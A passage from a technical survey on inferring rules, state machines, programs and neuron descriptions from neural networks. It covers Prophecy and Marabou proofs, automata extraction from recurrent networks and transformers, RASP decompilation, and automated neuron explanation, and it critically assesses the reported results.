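C = max(0, 0.5·A − 0.2·B)       D = max(0, −0.5·A + 0.1·B)
score for class 1 = C − D       score for class 2 = D − C
```

A neuron is *on* if its activation is above zero, and otherwise *off*. Here are five inputs with the state of the first layer:

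| Input (x, y) | A | B | Class chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | 1 |
| (1, 0) | on | on | 1 |
| (0, 1) | off | on | 2 |
| (4, 3) | on | on | 2 |
| (1, −1) | on | off | 1 |

Prophecy fits a *decision tree* to this table, which is a series of yes-or-no questions that sorts the inputs by class. Suppose the tree first asks whether A is on, and if so, whether B is on. The inputs with both neurons on belong to different classes, so Prophecy discards that path. The other two paths are pure, meaning that all their inputs have the same class, and each gives a rule:

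1. If A is on and B is off, the network chooses class 1 (support 2).
2. If A is off, the network chooses class 2 (support 1).

The first rule is true of every input. If A is on and B is off, C equals half of A, which is positive, and D is zero, so class 1 wins. The second rule is a false positive because for the input (−1, 0), both neurons are off and both scores are zero, so class 2 doesn't win. The same happens for a quarter of the plane, but none of the five inputs came from that quarter.

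On a real network, the user chooses a layer and an output property, such as "the network answers 5" or "the network's answer is correct". Prophecy records the layer's activations for a large set of inputs, fits the tree, and measures each rule's precision and recall on held-out data. It can then send a rule to Marabou, a solver for queries about neural networks. The 2019 version used only on/off conditions, but the current version can also compare an activation with any threshold.

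### Two rules for handwritten digits

Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate the tool on the digit-classifying network from the first section, whose last two layers have 32 and 10 neurons. They report these two rules, among others:

| | Rule for the digit 5 | Rule for the digit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Last (10 neurons) | Second to last (32 neurons) |
| Condition | Limits on all 10 activations | 7 neurons on, 8 off |
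| Support in the training images | 4,332 | 917 |
| Precision on test images | 100% | 94.66% |
| Recall on test images | 78.18% | 18.44% |
| Other digits ruled out by the solver | All 9 | 6 |
| Solver time | 15 seconds | 20 minutes |

The rule for 5 is less informative than the rule for 2, although it looks much better. It applies to the last layer, whose ten neurons give the scores for the ten digits. The rule requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and sets an upper limit on each of the others. Eight of these nine limits are below 2,202.6, so for those digits the rule only restates that 5 has the higher score. The limit for 9 is 2,664, so the solver has to rule out 9 by other means. The 2019 paper warned that rules from a layer too close to the output may be uninteresting for this reason. The rule for 2 comes from one layer earlier, before the network computes the scores. It reveals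 more about how the network gets its answer, but it covers less than a fifth of the 2s.

The proofs also cover fewer inputs than the rules do. For the digit 5, Prophecy takes the 4,332 training images that satisfy the rule and finds the lowest and highest value of each pixel and each last-layer activation. The solver then searches for an input whose pixels and activations all fall within these ranges but that scores higher for another digit than for 5. It finds none, so the network classifies every input within these ranges as a 5.

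A new image can satisfy the rule and still fall outside this region, for example because one pixel is brighter than in any of the 4,332 images. The region also contains images that nobody has drawn, some of which may look like gray noise. The proof establishes that the network answers 5 for those images too, but not whether 5 is the intended answer.

For the digit 2, Prophecy built the same kind of region from 917 images. The solver proved that no input in it scores higher for 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 than for 2, but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3. Prophecy then tries smaller regions. It first fixes the layer's activations to those of a single image but still lets the pixels vary within their ranges. If that fails, it fixes the pixels as well. This last step always succeeds because it covers only one image, whose classification is already known. A result of "proved" is therefore hard to interpret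 without knowing which region it covers.

### Splitting a proof at a layer

A proved rule can also serve as an intermediate step in a longer proof. Gopinath and colleagues tried this in 2019 on ACAS Xu, a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to keep drones from colliding with other aircraft. Their network, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, uses the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft to select one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

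One requirement lists ranges of distance, angle and speed for which the advice must be "clear of conflict". Reluplex, an earlier solver, needed about 31 minutes to prove it directly. The researchers instead looked for a rule at layer 5 and split the proof into two parts:

1. Every input in the required ranges satisfies the rule.
2. Every input that satisfies the rule gets the advice "clear of conflict".

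The first part involves only the network up to layer 5. The second part failed with the rule from the decision tree, so the researchers strengthened the rule until it fixed the state of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. The first part then took two minutes and the second took five.

For two other requirements, no single rule covered all the relevant inputs. The best rule covered 5,276 of 7,618 recorded inputs in one case and 256 of 441 in the other. The researchers had to divide the rest into many smaller checks and run them in parallel. For the first requirement, the longest check took 2 hours and 10 minutes, while a direct proof had not finished after 12 hours. This is useful in practice, but the checks may have taken much more computing time in total.

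Rare outputs are also harder to cover. At layer 5, the decision tree produced 834 rules for "clear of conflict", and the largest had a support of about 109,000 inputs. It produced 5,250 rules for the four turns, but none had a support above 2,133.

Some of the inferred properties were new to experts on the system. In one, the advice is "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is at a certain distance and certain angles, regardless of how fast either aircraft is flying. The experts confirmed that this property was valid.

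Rules can also save time when the network runs. If an image satisfies a reliable rule at an early layer, a program can return the predicted digit and skip the remaining layers. On a larger digit network, this saved 22% of the running time but lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%, which raised the number of errors per 10,000 images from 57 to 97.

### Activation patterns for a whole class

A decision tree divides each class among many rules. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, instead look for one pattern that most members of a class share. For each neuron, they compute the fraction of the class's training images that turn it on. The pattern requires the neuron to be on if this fraction is at least δ and off if it is at most 1 − δ. It places no condition on the other neurons.

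The table shows how many test images follow the pattern for the digit 1 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons:

| δ | Images of 1 that follow the pattern (of 1,135) | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

A lower δ gives a stricter pattern, because more neurons qualify and an image must match all of them.

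With δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that the network classifies every possible image that follows the pattern as 1. Unlike Prophecy's proof for the digit 5, this proof places no limits on the pixels, and it covers 84% of the test images of 1. With δ = 1.00, Marabou found images that follow the pattern but are classified as 0, 2, 8 or 9. Stricter patterns are easier to prove partly because they fix the states of more neurons, which leaves fewer neurons for the solver to split into cases. With n undecided neurons, the solver may have to consider up to 2^n combinations.

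Most earlier proofs about networks used a different kind of specification, which requires the network to give the same answer for all images within a small distance of a known one. Such specifications hardly ever apply to new images. In one example, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, a test image of the digit 1 differs from the nearest training image by 0.53 in at least one pixel. But changing each pixel of that training image by at most 0.2 can make the network answer 8, so any region that the solver can verify around the training image is too small to include the test image.

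Geng and colleagues suggest that their proved pattern is, to some extent, a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. This seems too generous, because the pattern describes what one network treats as a 1, and the same neurons would probably represent something else after retraining. The proof also covers any meaningless image that turns on the right neurons.

The results were weaker on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. No pattern existed with δ = 1.00, and the researchers had to consider only inputs that both matched a pattern and were within a limited distance of a known image. They also checked for only one wrong answer per image. At the largest distance, the solver succeeded for three of seven images.

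A pattern may also contain conditions that the proof doesn't need. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, drop one neuron at a time, use the Marabou solver to check whether the proof still succeeds, and restore the neuron if it doesn't. Like Houdini, the procedure works by deletion, but it deletes conditions the proof doesn't need. For the digit 0, it took 751 solver calls to reduce the pattern from 751 neurons to 480, and the share of test images that follow the pattern rose from 71.5% to 98.8%. A faster version that drops random groups of neurons needed only 33 calls, but it kept 532 neurons and covered 93.0% of the images.

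These shares may overstate how much the solver has proved. The researchers accept a pattern if the solver proves it for all inputs or only for inputs near a known image, so an image can follow the pattern but not be covered by the proof.

Proofs were infeasible for VGG-19, a much larger image network with 8,192 neurons in the layers studied, so the researchers estimated the necessary neurons from images altered to fool the network. The resulting patterns covered about 40% of each class's training images. When the researchers altered covered images to make the network answer wrongly, none of the altered images still matched its original pattern. This is promising for detecting attacks, but a well-informed attacker would try to preserve the pattern, which these attacks did not do.

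### Predicting a network's mistakes

An unproven rule can still be useful as a warning. Prophecy can infer separate rules for correct and incorrect answers and check them while the network is in use. It labels the network's answer "correct" if the new input satisfies more of the rules for correct answers, "incorrect" if it satisfies more of the rules for incorrect answers, and "uncertain" if there is a tie. For image networks, using the decision trees instead of searching a list of rules made this check about 70% faster.

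A good network makes few errors, so rules that predict errors have little support. In the digit network, one such rule was supported by 54 training images. Of the test images it flagged, 80% were misclassified, but it flagged only 30% of all misclassified test images.

Gopinath and colleagues then tried the method on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions and can classify an image by choosing the caption that fits best. CLIP correctly classified 98.12% of 5,173 images of cars and trucks. The researchers recorded 263,168 activations per image at one layer for all 97 misclassified images and 400 of the correctly classified ones.

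The best rule for errors set thresholds on three activations. It matched 21 of the 48 errors in the training set and none of the 300 correct cases, so its training precision was 100%. On the test set, its precision was 36% (4 of 11 images), and it missed 45 of the 49 errors. About a third of the test images were errors, so 11 images picked at random would have included three or four. The rule for correct answers had a test precision of 67%, the same as the share of correct answers among all the test images. Neither rule did noticeably better than guessing, though the researchers see potential in them.

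The number of activations makes such failures likely. Suppose a fair coin flip decided whether each of the 263,168 activations was on or off for each image. With five errors and five correct answers, the probability that a particular activation is on for every error and off for every correct answer is 1/2^10, or 1/1,024, so about 257 activations would follow this pattern. Each would fit these 10 images perfectly but do no better than chance on new ones. Even with 18 images, we would expect about one such activation.

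Real activations often rise and fall together, so they offer fewer separate chances for a coincidence than independent ones would. But a decision tree can choose any threshold for each activation and combine several activations, which adds many more chances. As a rough estimate from the bound in the previous section, a rule that passed on all 21 images could still fail on up to 52% of the inputs that satisfy its condition, even with only one fixed candidate per activation. By contrast, the rule for the digit 5 was supported by 4,332 images, and there were only ten activations to choose from.

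Daikon is designed to filter out coincidences before it reports results, whereas Prophecy relies on held-out data. The held-out data exposed the problem here, but the training precision alone would have been very misleading.

Despite the CLIP result, activations can contain signs of coming errors. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave a language model 444 programming tasks and recorded its activations just before it began to write. A weighted sum of these activations predicted whether the code would be correct with an AUROC of 0.881 on held-out tasks, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. A weighted sum can use a weak signal spread over many neurons, which thresholds on three neurons would probably miss. But it produces a score rather than a rule that a person could read or a solver could easily use.

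### Attempts on language models

In *NEUROLOGIC*, Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025) infer readable rules from language models that classify text. They find the neurons that best separate each class from the others and choose a threshold for each neuron, which gives the conditions used in the rules. They applied this to DistilBERT, a six-layer model, trained to sort tweets by emotion. To find out what a condition responds to, they hide a word and check whether the condition stops holding. On four small benchmarks with simpler networks, the rules agreed with the network on 90% to 93% of inputs.

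*J-Miner* (2026) builds its rules from words instead of neurons. It records which words a model's internal activations point to most strongly, including words that are not in the text, and combines 16 of them into a score. On held-out texts, this score agreed with the model's decision 88.8% of the time on average, compared with 71.7% for a score based on 16 words from the text itself. The activations therefore add information, but the score still only approximates the model's decisions.

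Neither method proves anything about the model. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, attempted proofs for three classifiers that flag toxic text, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded the final activations for 10,000 toxic texts and drew a box around them, after rotating the axes to get a tighter fit. They then asked whether the classifier flags every point in the box. They checked only the last step of the computation, a weighted sum with weights w_i and a constant b. If activation i ranges from l_i to u_i, the lowest possible sum is

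z_min = Σ min(w_i·l_i, w_i·u_i) + b.

If even this point is above the classifier's threshold, so is the rest of the box. The calculation is exact and needs no solver.

Every box failed for all three classifiers. The researchers describe the failures as safety holes, but the failures are weaker evidence than that term suggests. If a classifier misses even one of the recorded texts, any box around all of them must fail. The boxes also failed with a threshold low enough to catch every toxic text in the evaluation set. However, the lowest-scoring point in a box combines the worst value on every axis, and no text may produce that combination. Kezins and colleagues could not convert any of these points back into text.

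The boxes also fit new texts poorly. For Llama, a box built from 9,900 toxic texts contained only 23% of new ones, largely because the box has so many axes. On any one axis, a new text has only a 2/9,901 chance of falling outside the range of the earlier 9,900. But Llama has 4,096 axes, and if they varied independently, only about 44% of new texts would be within range on all of them.

Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, use interventions instead of proofs. They replace an activation with a baseline value, such as its average, and check whether the model's answer changes from right to wrong or the reverse. To save time, they replace whole groups of activations and subdivide only the groups that might contain an influential one. They then infer a rule that predicts which questions the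 replacement will affect. For arithmetic questions, the conditions they consider for these rules include "the first number is divisible by 3" and "the result is between 175 and 200".

Across six combinations of model and task, with models of up to 7 billion parameters, there were 1,749 influential activations. Only 399 of these, or 23%, had a rule that predicted the effect well on held-out cases (a correlation of at least 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Replacing all the influential activations at once ruined at least 97.6% of the correct arithmetic answers. This shows that the model depends on the group as a whole, but it is little evidence for any single rule. Still, unlike Prophecy, the method tests whether an activation contributes to an output. An activation can accompany an output without contributing to it, just as a program can always make two calls in the same order even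 if that order isn't required.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) presents a proof for a model the size of GPT-2, but only after changing the model. The researchers removed the normalization steps, which rescale activations between layers, and replaced some *attention heads*, which move information between words, with short programs. A solver could then check a claim about three connections that help the model close quotation marks. The proof covers a specified list of 1,280 prompts.

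## State machines and programs extracted from neural networks

For a network that reads sequences, a state machine could be a fuller description than an activation rule, because it gives an answer for every possible sequence. The L* algorithm's membership queries are easy to answer for networks, which start each run from the same state and usually give the same answer to the same input. Equivalence queries are as hard as for any other system, and the methods differ mainly in what they use instead.

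### Querying a recurrent network

A *recurrent neural network* reads a sequence one symbol at a time, updating a list of numbers called its *state vector* after each symbol. It classifies the sequence using only the last vector. Early extraction methods divided the possible vectors into fixed regions and treated each region as a state. But if a vector has 50 numbers, even splitting each number's range in half gives 2^50 regions.

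Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, combined L* with a coarse division of the network's state vectors into regions. L* builds one candidate machine from the network's answers, and the regions give another. The two machines would agree if both described the network correctly, so the method searches for disagreements between them.

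Suppose a network has learned which sequences of calls are legal for the file object from the earlier sections, and L* has proposed the machine with the states closed, open and error. The method explores both machines together, starting from the empty sequence. If the network and L*'s machine classify a sequence differently, that sequence is a counterexample. The method also checks that each region matches only one of L*'s states.

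Now suppose the vectors after `open close` and `open close open` fall in the same region. L*'s machine puts these sequences in different states, closed and open, and `read` is legal only in the second. The method therefore adds `read` to both sequences and runs them on the network:

- If the network rejects `open close read` and accepts `open close open read`, L*'s machine is right about both. The region contains two vectors that behave differently, so the method splits it.
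- If the network gives any other pair of answers, L*'s machine is wrong about at least one sequence, which becomes a counterexample.

Every counterexample is a real disagreement with the network, so the network's outputs support every state in L*'s final machine. But the two machines can agree and still both be wrong about the network. To avoid stopping too early, the method starts with one accepted and one rejected example, and its first split creates up to 1,024 regions.

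Weiss and colleagues trained 54 networks on randomly generated languages (sets of accepted sequences). With a limit of 30 seconds per network, the method recovered exactly the intended language for 36 of the networks.

The method also found errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network was trained to recognize balanced parentheses mixed with letters, and it classified all of its roughly 44,600 training sequences correctly. As L* received counterexamples, the machine it built handled increasingly deep nesting. The next-to-last counterexample was an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted, and the extracted machine described balanced parentheses almost correctly. When the researchers searched random sequences for counterexamples instead, they found no such error.

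Another network learned to recognize simple email addresses and made no mistakes on 40,000 training sequences and 2,000 test sequences. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted `25.net`, which has no @ sign. Random testing found no errors in 400 seconds. The counterexamples found during extraction were valuable, but the extracted machine was useless in this case. It had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training sequences was close to random.

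### Transformers and the missing state vector

A *transformer*, the kind of network behind current language models, processes the positions of a sequence in parallel instead of passing a single state vector from one symbol to the next. Its attention heads let each position use information from others. Its answer after ten symbols can therefore depend directly on all ten, whereas a recurrent network needs only its previous state vector and the newest symbol.

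In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) trained a recurrent network to imitate a transformer. The network learned to give the same answers as the transformer and to finish with a state vector close to the transformer's final activations. The researchers then used the method of Weiss and colleagues to extract an automaton from the recurrent network.

They tested this on BERT transformers with 16 languages that a finite state machine can recognize. For the 11 languages the transformers learned, the extracted machines agreed with them on 95% to 100% of sequences. For four of the other five, agreement was between 69% and 76%.

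The fifth was parity, in which the network must tell whether a sequence has an odd or even number of ones. The extracted machine agreed with the transformer on 99.6% of sequences, but the imitation agreed with the transformer on only 49.9%. If both figures come from the same sequences, the machine must have disagreed with the imitation, which it was supposed to describe, about half the time. The machine's high agreement with the transformer is therefore weak evidence that the method worked. The transformer may have given nearly every sequence the same answer, which a very simple machine could match by accident.

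The researchers also argue that the transformers that failed to learn a rule memorized sequences instead, because the machines extracted from them had about 30 states. In one of their examples, the language of binary numbers divisible by three, the machine matched only 69% of the transformer's answers, so its extra states may have come from the imitation or from L*'s difficulty with irregular behavior.

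Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, consider the imitation unnecessary and use the transformer's activations just before the output as the state vector. Their method extracts *Moore machines*, which attach an output label to every state and so allow more answers than "accept" and "reject". For each of seven languages, they trained three transformers with one layer and 16 activations per position. The method recovered the intended machine in 19 of the 21 runs.

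Two of these 19 successes are misleading. The transformers for parity made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and on the last ten positions of 100-symbol sequences they did no better than guessing. Yet the method returned the correct parity machine in two of three runs. Its search starts with short sequences, on which the transformers were right. The extracted machines therefore did not match the transformers' behavior on long inputs.

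The reverse happened when the researchers trained transformers only on accepted sequences. For the language of sequences that contain only ones, a correct machine needs an error state for sequences with a zero. The training data contained no such sequences, and the transformers did not learn the error state. The extracted machines also lacked it and matched the transformers on every test sequence, so they accurately described networks that had learned the wrong language. Specification miners have the same problem when they are given only accepted traces.

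In all of this work, L* uses only the answers to its queries, and the activations only help to find counterexamples. The machines of Weiss and colleagues, and of Adriaensen and Maene, therefore describe how a network classifies sequences, not how it computes the result. The machines of Zhang and colleagues describe the imitation, and the transformer only as far as the two agree. Adriaensen and Maene see their machines' states as regions of the transformer's activations. This is less informative than it sounds, because in their main experiment they trained the transformer to output the name of the current state, so the activations one step before that output have to distinguish the states.

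### Decompiling transformers into RASP

A network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, completely determine its computation, so a program describing that computation could in principle be extracted from them. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, February 2026) describes a way to extract one from a transformer. RASP is a small programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. In the paper's version, `select` scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, and `aggregate` averages a variable over the positions, weighted by those scores. Other operations transform each position separately or turn a variable into scores for the next symbol.

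The first step translates the weights into an equivalent program. The translation is exact if a fixed linear calculation can replace each of the transformer's normalization steps. The programs can be enormous because they need a separate variable for every path that information can take. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol in a sequence, the program had 56 lines for a one-layer model and 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer model.

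The second step removes whatever the model's answers don't depend on. The researchers replace inputs to an operation with constants and keep the change if the answers stay nearly the same. They also try to replace large tables of numbers with simple named operations, such as "equals". Both programs for finding the most frequent symbol shrank to the same three lines, which average the symbols seen so far to get each one's share and choose the symbol with the largest. For the sequence b, a, b, c, the shares are 50% for b and 25% each for a and c, so the answer is b.

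The program for copying a sequence without repeated symbols is nearly as short. In outline:

```
previous = the symbol just before each position
next     = the symbol at the position where previous
           equals the current symbol
output next
```

When a model copying 14, 23, 6, 9 has just output 23, it locates the position after 23 in the input and outputs the number there, 6. Researchers had already proposed this mechanism for transformers, but here the method found it automatically.

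The transformers had one to four layers and widths of 16 to 256. Huang and colleagues trained them on sequences of up to 50 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 150. They measured each program's match accuracy, the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the model at every position that counts. They counted a decompilation as successful if match accuracy was at least 90%, so a successful program may differ from the model on up to one input in ten.

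| Type of task | Did the best model handle longer sequences? | Tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting, counting and copying | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithms | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

A failed decompilation is weak evidence that a model has no simple program. The researchers argue that models that fail on longer sequences probably don't contain a short program, so failing to decompile them is a finding about transformers rather than a fault in the method. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain the five failures in the third row. Those models made no errors on sequences of up to 150 symbols, but the linear replacement for their normalization steps did not work. One of them recognizes parentheses nested up to 3 deep, although the method succeeded for depths of 2, 4 and 12.

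The table also includes only the best model for each task. When the researchers trained ten models for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random starting point, the method could decompile 56 of the 80, ranging from all ten for sorting to one for counting. On one task, it decompiled two models although none of the ten handled longer sequences, so the link between the two was not strict.

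Even a successful program may need some interpretation. The sorting program contains an operation that none of the named operations could replace, so the researchers worked out its role from sample inputs and outputs.

### A network designed for extraction

Another approach is to build a network that is easy to turn into code. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, January 2026) introduced the Discrete Transformer, which keeps every quantity as a separate number instead of mixing many quantities in its activations, as an ordinary transformer does. Each attention head copies a number from one position, and each small arithmetic unit usually combines two numbers. During training, the network gradually moves from using soft mixtures of possible inputs to making a definite choice among them.

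The extraction then uses recorded runs much as Daikon does. For each attention head, it tests whether the recorded attention patterns fit one of two templates, in which the head either always attends a fixed number of positions back or selects the largest or smallest value in a window. For each arithmetic unit, it records inputs and outputs and runs an evolutionary search for a formula that fits them. It uses the output weights to determine how to combine the pieces into a Python program.

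One task gives the network a series of bits and asks whether exactly one of the last two is 1. With x for the current bit and p for the previous one, the extracted program amounts to this:

```
m      = 3.57·(p − 0.41)·(x − 0.41) − 0.61
output = −0.56·m + 0.17·x + 0.17·p
```

Multiplying out the brackets gives approximately x + p − 2xp, which equals 1 if exactly one bit is 1, and 0 otherwise. The program uses two attention heads and one arithmetic unit in a single layer.

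The 29 tasks include sums, logical operations and simple physics. On 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the extracted program was always correct, compared with 21 for MIPS, an earlier method for recurrent networks. The new method also produced programs with small errors for five tasks with continuous values, which MIPS can't handle. Where the new method failed, accuracy ranged from 99% on adding binary numbers, through 67% on a division task, to 2% on a task about motion in a magnetic field.

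These percentages compare the program's answers with the correct ones, not with the network's, so a score of 2% could mean either that the network failed to learn the task or that the extraction failed to describe the network. Zhang and colleagues also left out tasks whose rules their formulas could not express, such as recognizing palindromes, so the success rate applies only to tasks that suit the method.

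The design lets researchers see that different programs can produce the same behavior. The network normally used arithmetic to find the larger of two numbers. With its arithmetic units removed, it learned to copy the larger number with an attention head. A specification inferred from inputs and outputs would be the same for both versions.

### Testing claimed states against known ones

Sorting a network's activations into groups and counting the transitions between them always produces some state machine, whether or not the groups mean anything. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this procedure on data with known states. The first version appeared in May, and a later revision replaced its experiments and main results.

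The data come from *hidden Markov models*, processes that move at random between hidden states and emit a visible symbol at each step. The main model has four states and six symbols. From the first state, for example, it stays there with probability 0.7, moves to the second with probability 0.2 and moves to the third with probability 0.1. In the easy version, three of the four states each emit a characteristic symbol more than 70% of the time. In the hard version, no state emits any symbol more than a quarter of the time.

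X trained 15 transformers with two layers and a width of 64 to predict the next symbol, five for each of three levels of difficulty. All of them came close to the best possible predictions. He then sorted their activations into four clusters, used known labels to match the clusters to the hidden states, and counted the transitions between clusters in new sequences. The table shows how far the resulting transition probabilities were from the true ones, measured by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match:

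| Version | Trained network | Untrained network | Trained network, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

The procedure did best on the easy version, but it did almost as well there on networks with random weights, so this result is weak evidence that transformers learn the hidden states. This is probably because even a network with random weights responds differently to different symbols, and in the easy version a symbol is nearly enough to identify the state. Only the medium version shows a clear benefit from training. In the hard version, the procedure did no better than chance.

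X also tested whether the clusters affect the output by replacing one activation with another, from either the same cluster or a different one, and measuring how much the prediction changed. In the easy version, the change averaged 0.009 for the same cluster and 0.236 for a different one. In the hard version, the changes were only 0.001 and 0.003. These results support the clusters in the first two versions, but the test may be lenient, because the label of the recorded activations suggests that they come from the end of the last layer, where similar activations would lead to similar predictions anyway.

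In the hard version, the data came from a four-state process and the transformers predicted it almost as well as possible, but the procedure found no four-state machine in their activations. Even an ideal observer who knew all the probabilities would guess the current state correctly only 38% of the time, so a network might do better to track the probability of each state than to settle on one. Good prediction is also easier here than it sounds, because the symbols are close to random.

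X specified how many states the procedure should find and used the true labels to name them. Someone studying an ordinary language model would have neither the number of states nor the labels.

### Hidden Markov models in pretrained language models

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (July 2026), Dai, Gao and colleagues tested 12 general language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models long series of symbols from 75 hidden Markov models and asked for the next symbol. The language models had no extra training for this task, but their predictions generally approached the best possible ones as the series grew longer.

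The researchers compared these predictions with those of several known algorithms, none of which matched the language models in every setting. The closest were *n-gram* methods, which predict from the last few symbols, and spectral methods, which estimate the hidden process from the frequencies of short sequences.

The researchers trained probes on one model, Qwen-3-1.7B. A probe is a simple linear formula that estimates a quantity from a model's activations. These probes estimated quantities from the candidate algorithms, such as their scores for the next symbol. They then changed the activations so that the probe gave the value for a different series, and checked whether the model's prediction changed to match.

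In both of the settings studied closely, a probe could recover the scores of an algorithm that uses only the latest symbol. Changing those scores altered the model's prediction when the latest symbol nearly identified the hidden state, but had almost no effect when good prediction required combining many symbols. The model apparently relied on the scores only in the first setting.

Scores from the last four symbols had a strong effect in both settings. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models learn approximations based on a limited window of recent symbols, similar to what an algorithm called gradient descent would learn. The claim about a limited window has reasonable support, but the interventions cannot show the similarity to gradient descent. They changed a set of scores for the next symbol, which should affect the prediction however the model calculated those scores.

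They had stronger evidence for a small transformer with one layer and a width of 64, which they trained on a single three-state hidden Markov model. Its output weights almost exactly matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols. They did not extract a state machine or program that could run in place of any of the pretrained models.

Other work on large models leaves the same gap. Park and Choi (2026) propose in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* that language models reuse internal states much as automata do, but their evidence comes only from behavior, and they extract no states. The machines that Cho and colleagues learned from AI agents describe the order of an agent's actions, not the network's computation. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to be expressible as a simple RASP program, because its training data are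 so varied. They find short programs for individual tasks more plausible, since real language models contain attention heads that work like their copying program, but they have not yet tried to extract such a program.

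## Descriptions of neurons and features inferred from their activations

An activation rule relates a network's activations to its output but does not cover what in the input produces those activations. To find out, researchers describe components one at a time, usually in ordinary words such as "activates on days of the week". Each description is an inferred specification for one component and implies a prediction for every input. Researchers used to write these descriptions by hand after examining examples, which takes far too long for a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons.

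### Writing and scoring a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work. They used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, in four steps:

1. Run GPT-2 on a large collection of text and keep the passages that activate a neuron most strongly.
2. Show GPT-4 these passages, with the neuron's activation next to each word, and ask for a short description of what the activating words share.
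3. Give GPT-4 the description and some other passages without activations, and have it predict the activation on each word.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

If a_i is the real activation on word i, s_i is the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, the score is

Σ(s_i − s̄)(a_i − ā) / √(Σ(s_i − s̄)² · Σ(a_i − ā)²).

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and a score of 0 means they do not track them. Scale doesn't matter, so predictions that are always double the actual activations still score 1.

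More than 1,000 neurons got a description that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, according to OpenAI, where the researchers worked. Scores improved when GPT-4 suggested possible counterexamples and then revised its description to fit the neuron's activations on them, but people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4.

Oca deletes a candidate after a single violation. Correlation is much more forgiving, as an invented example shows.

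Suppose a neuron activates in 1,000 of 100,000 passages, on one word in each. The 20 strongest activations are all on names of months, so GPT-4 proposes the description "months of the year". But only 300 of the 1,000 activating words are months. The other 700, which activate the neuron more weakly, are words such as "third" and "harvest". Months also appear in 100 passages where the neuron doesn't activate.

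Of the 400 passages that mention a month, 300 activate the neuron, so the description's precision is 75%. Its recall is 300/1,000, or 30%.

These errors barely lower the score, which is calculated from ten passages, five with top activations and five chosen at random. For simplicity, this example uses only the highest activation in each passage. If the real values are 10, 9, 9, 8 and 8 for the top five and zero for the random ones, and GPT-4 predicts 10 for every month and zero for everything else, the score is 0.99. The description is wrong about 800 of the 100,000 passages, so five random passages include a mistake only about 4% of the time. Even if one did contain a missed word with an activation of 3, the score would still be 0.97.

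The 700 missed words matter only if later layers of the network depend on an activation of 3.

### Neurons and learned features

Daikon takes variables, their names and method boundaries from the code, but researchers who study a neural network have to choose which components to describe. Neurons are the obvious choice because the network computes one number for each, but a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

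One explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of activations. Here is an invented case with three features and two neurons:

| Feature in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Month | 1 | 0 |
| Color | 0 | 1 |
| Fruit | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Later layers can distinguish all three features if only one is present at a time. But someone who looked only at neuron 1's strongest activations would call it a month neuron and miss its response to fruit. When a month and a color occur together, they produce activations of 1 and 1, which look like an especially strong fruit feature, so superposition works best for features that rarely occur together.

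A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of learned features:

x = f_1(x)·d_1 + f_2(x)·d_2 + … + error.

Each d_j is a fixed combination of activations, and f_j(x) is the strength of feature j on this input, which is never negative. Training reduces the error while penalizing the use of many features at once. In the example, the activations (0.7, 0.7) could represent a fruit of strength 1, or a month and a color of strength 0.7 each. If the penalty is the sum of the strengths, it is 1 for the fruit and 1.4 for the month and color, so training favors the fruit. When the text contains a month and a color of strength 1 each, training would still favor a fruit, of strength 1.43, because the penalty for the correct features is 2.

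Researchers can then describe the learned features the same way they describe neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers have used a similar procedure on features from Claude 3 Sonnet. EleutherAI, a research organization, estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

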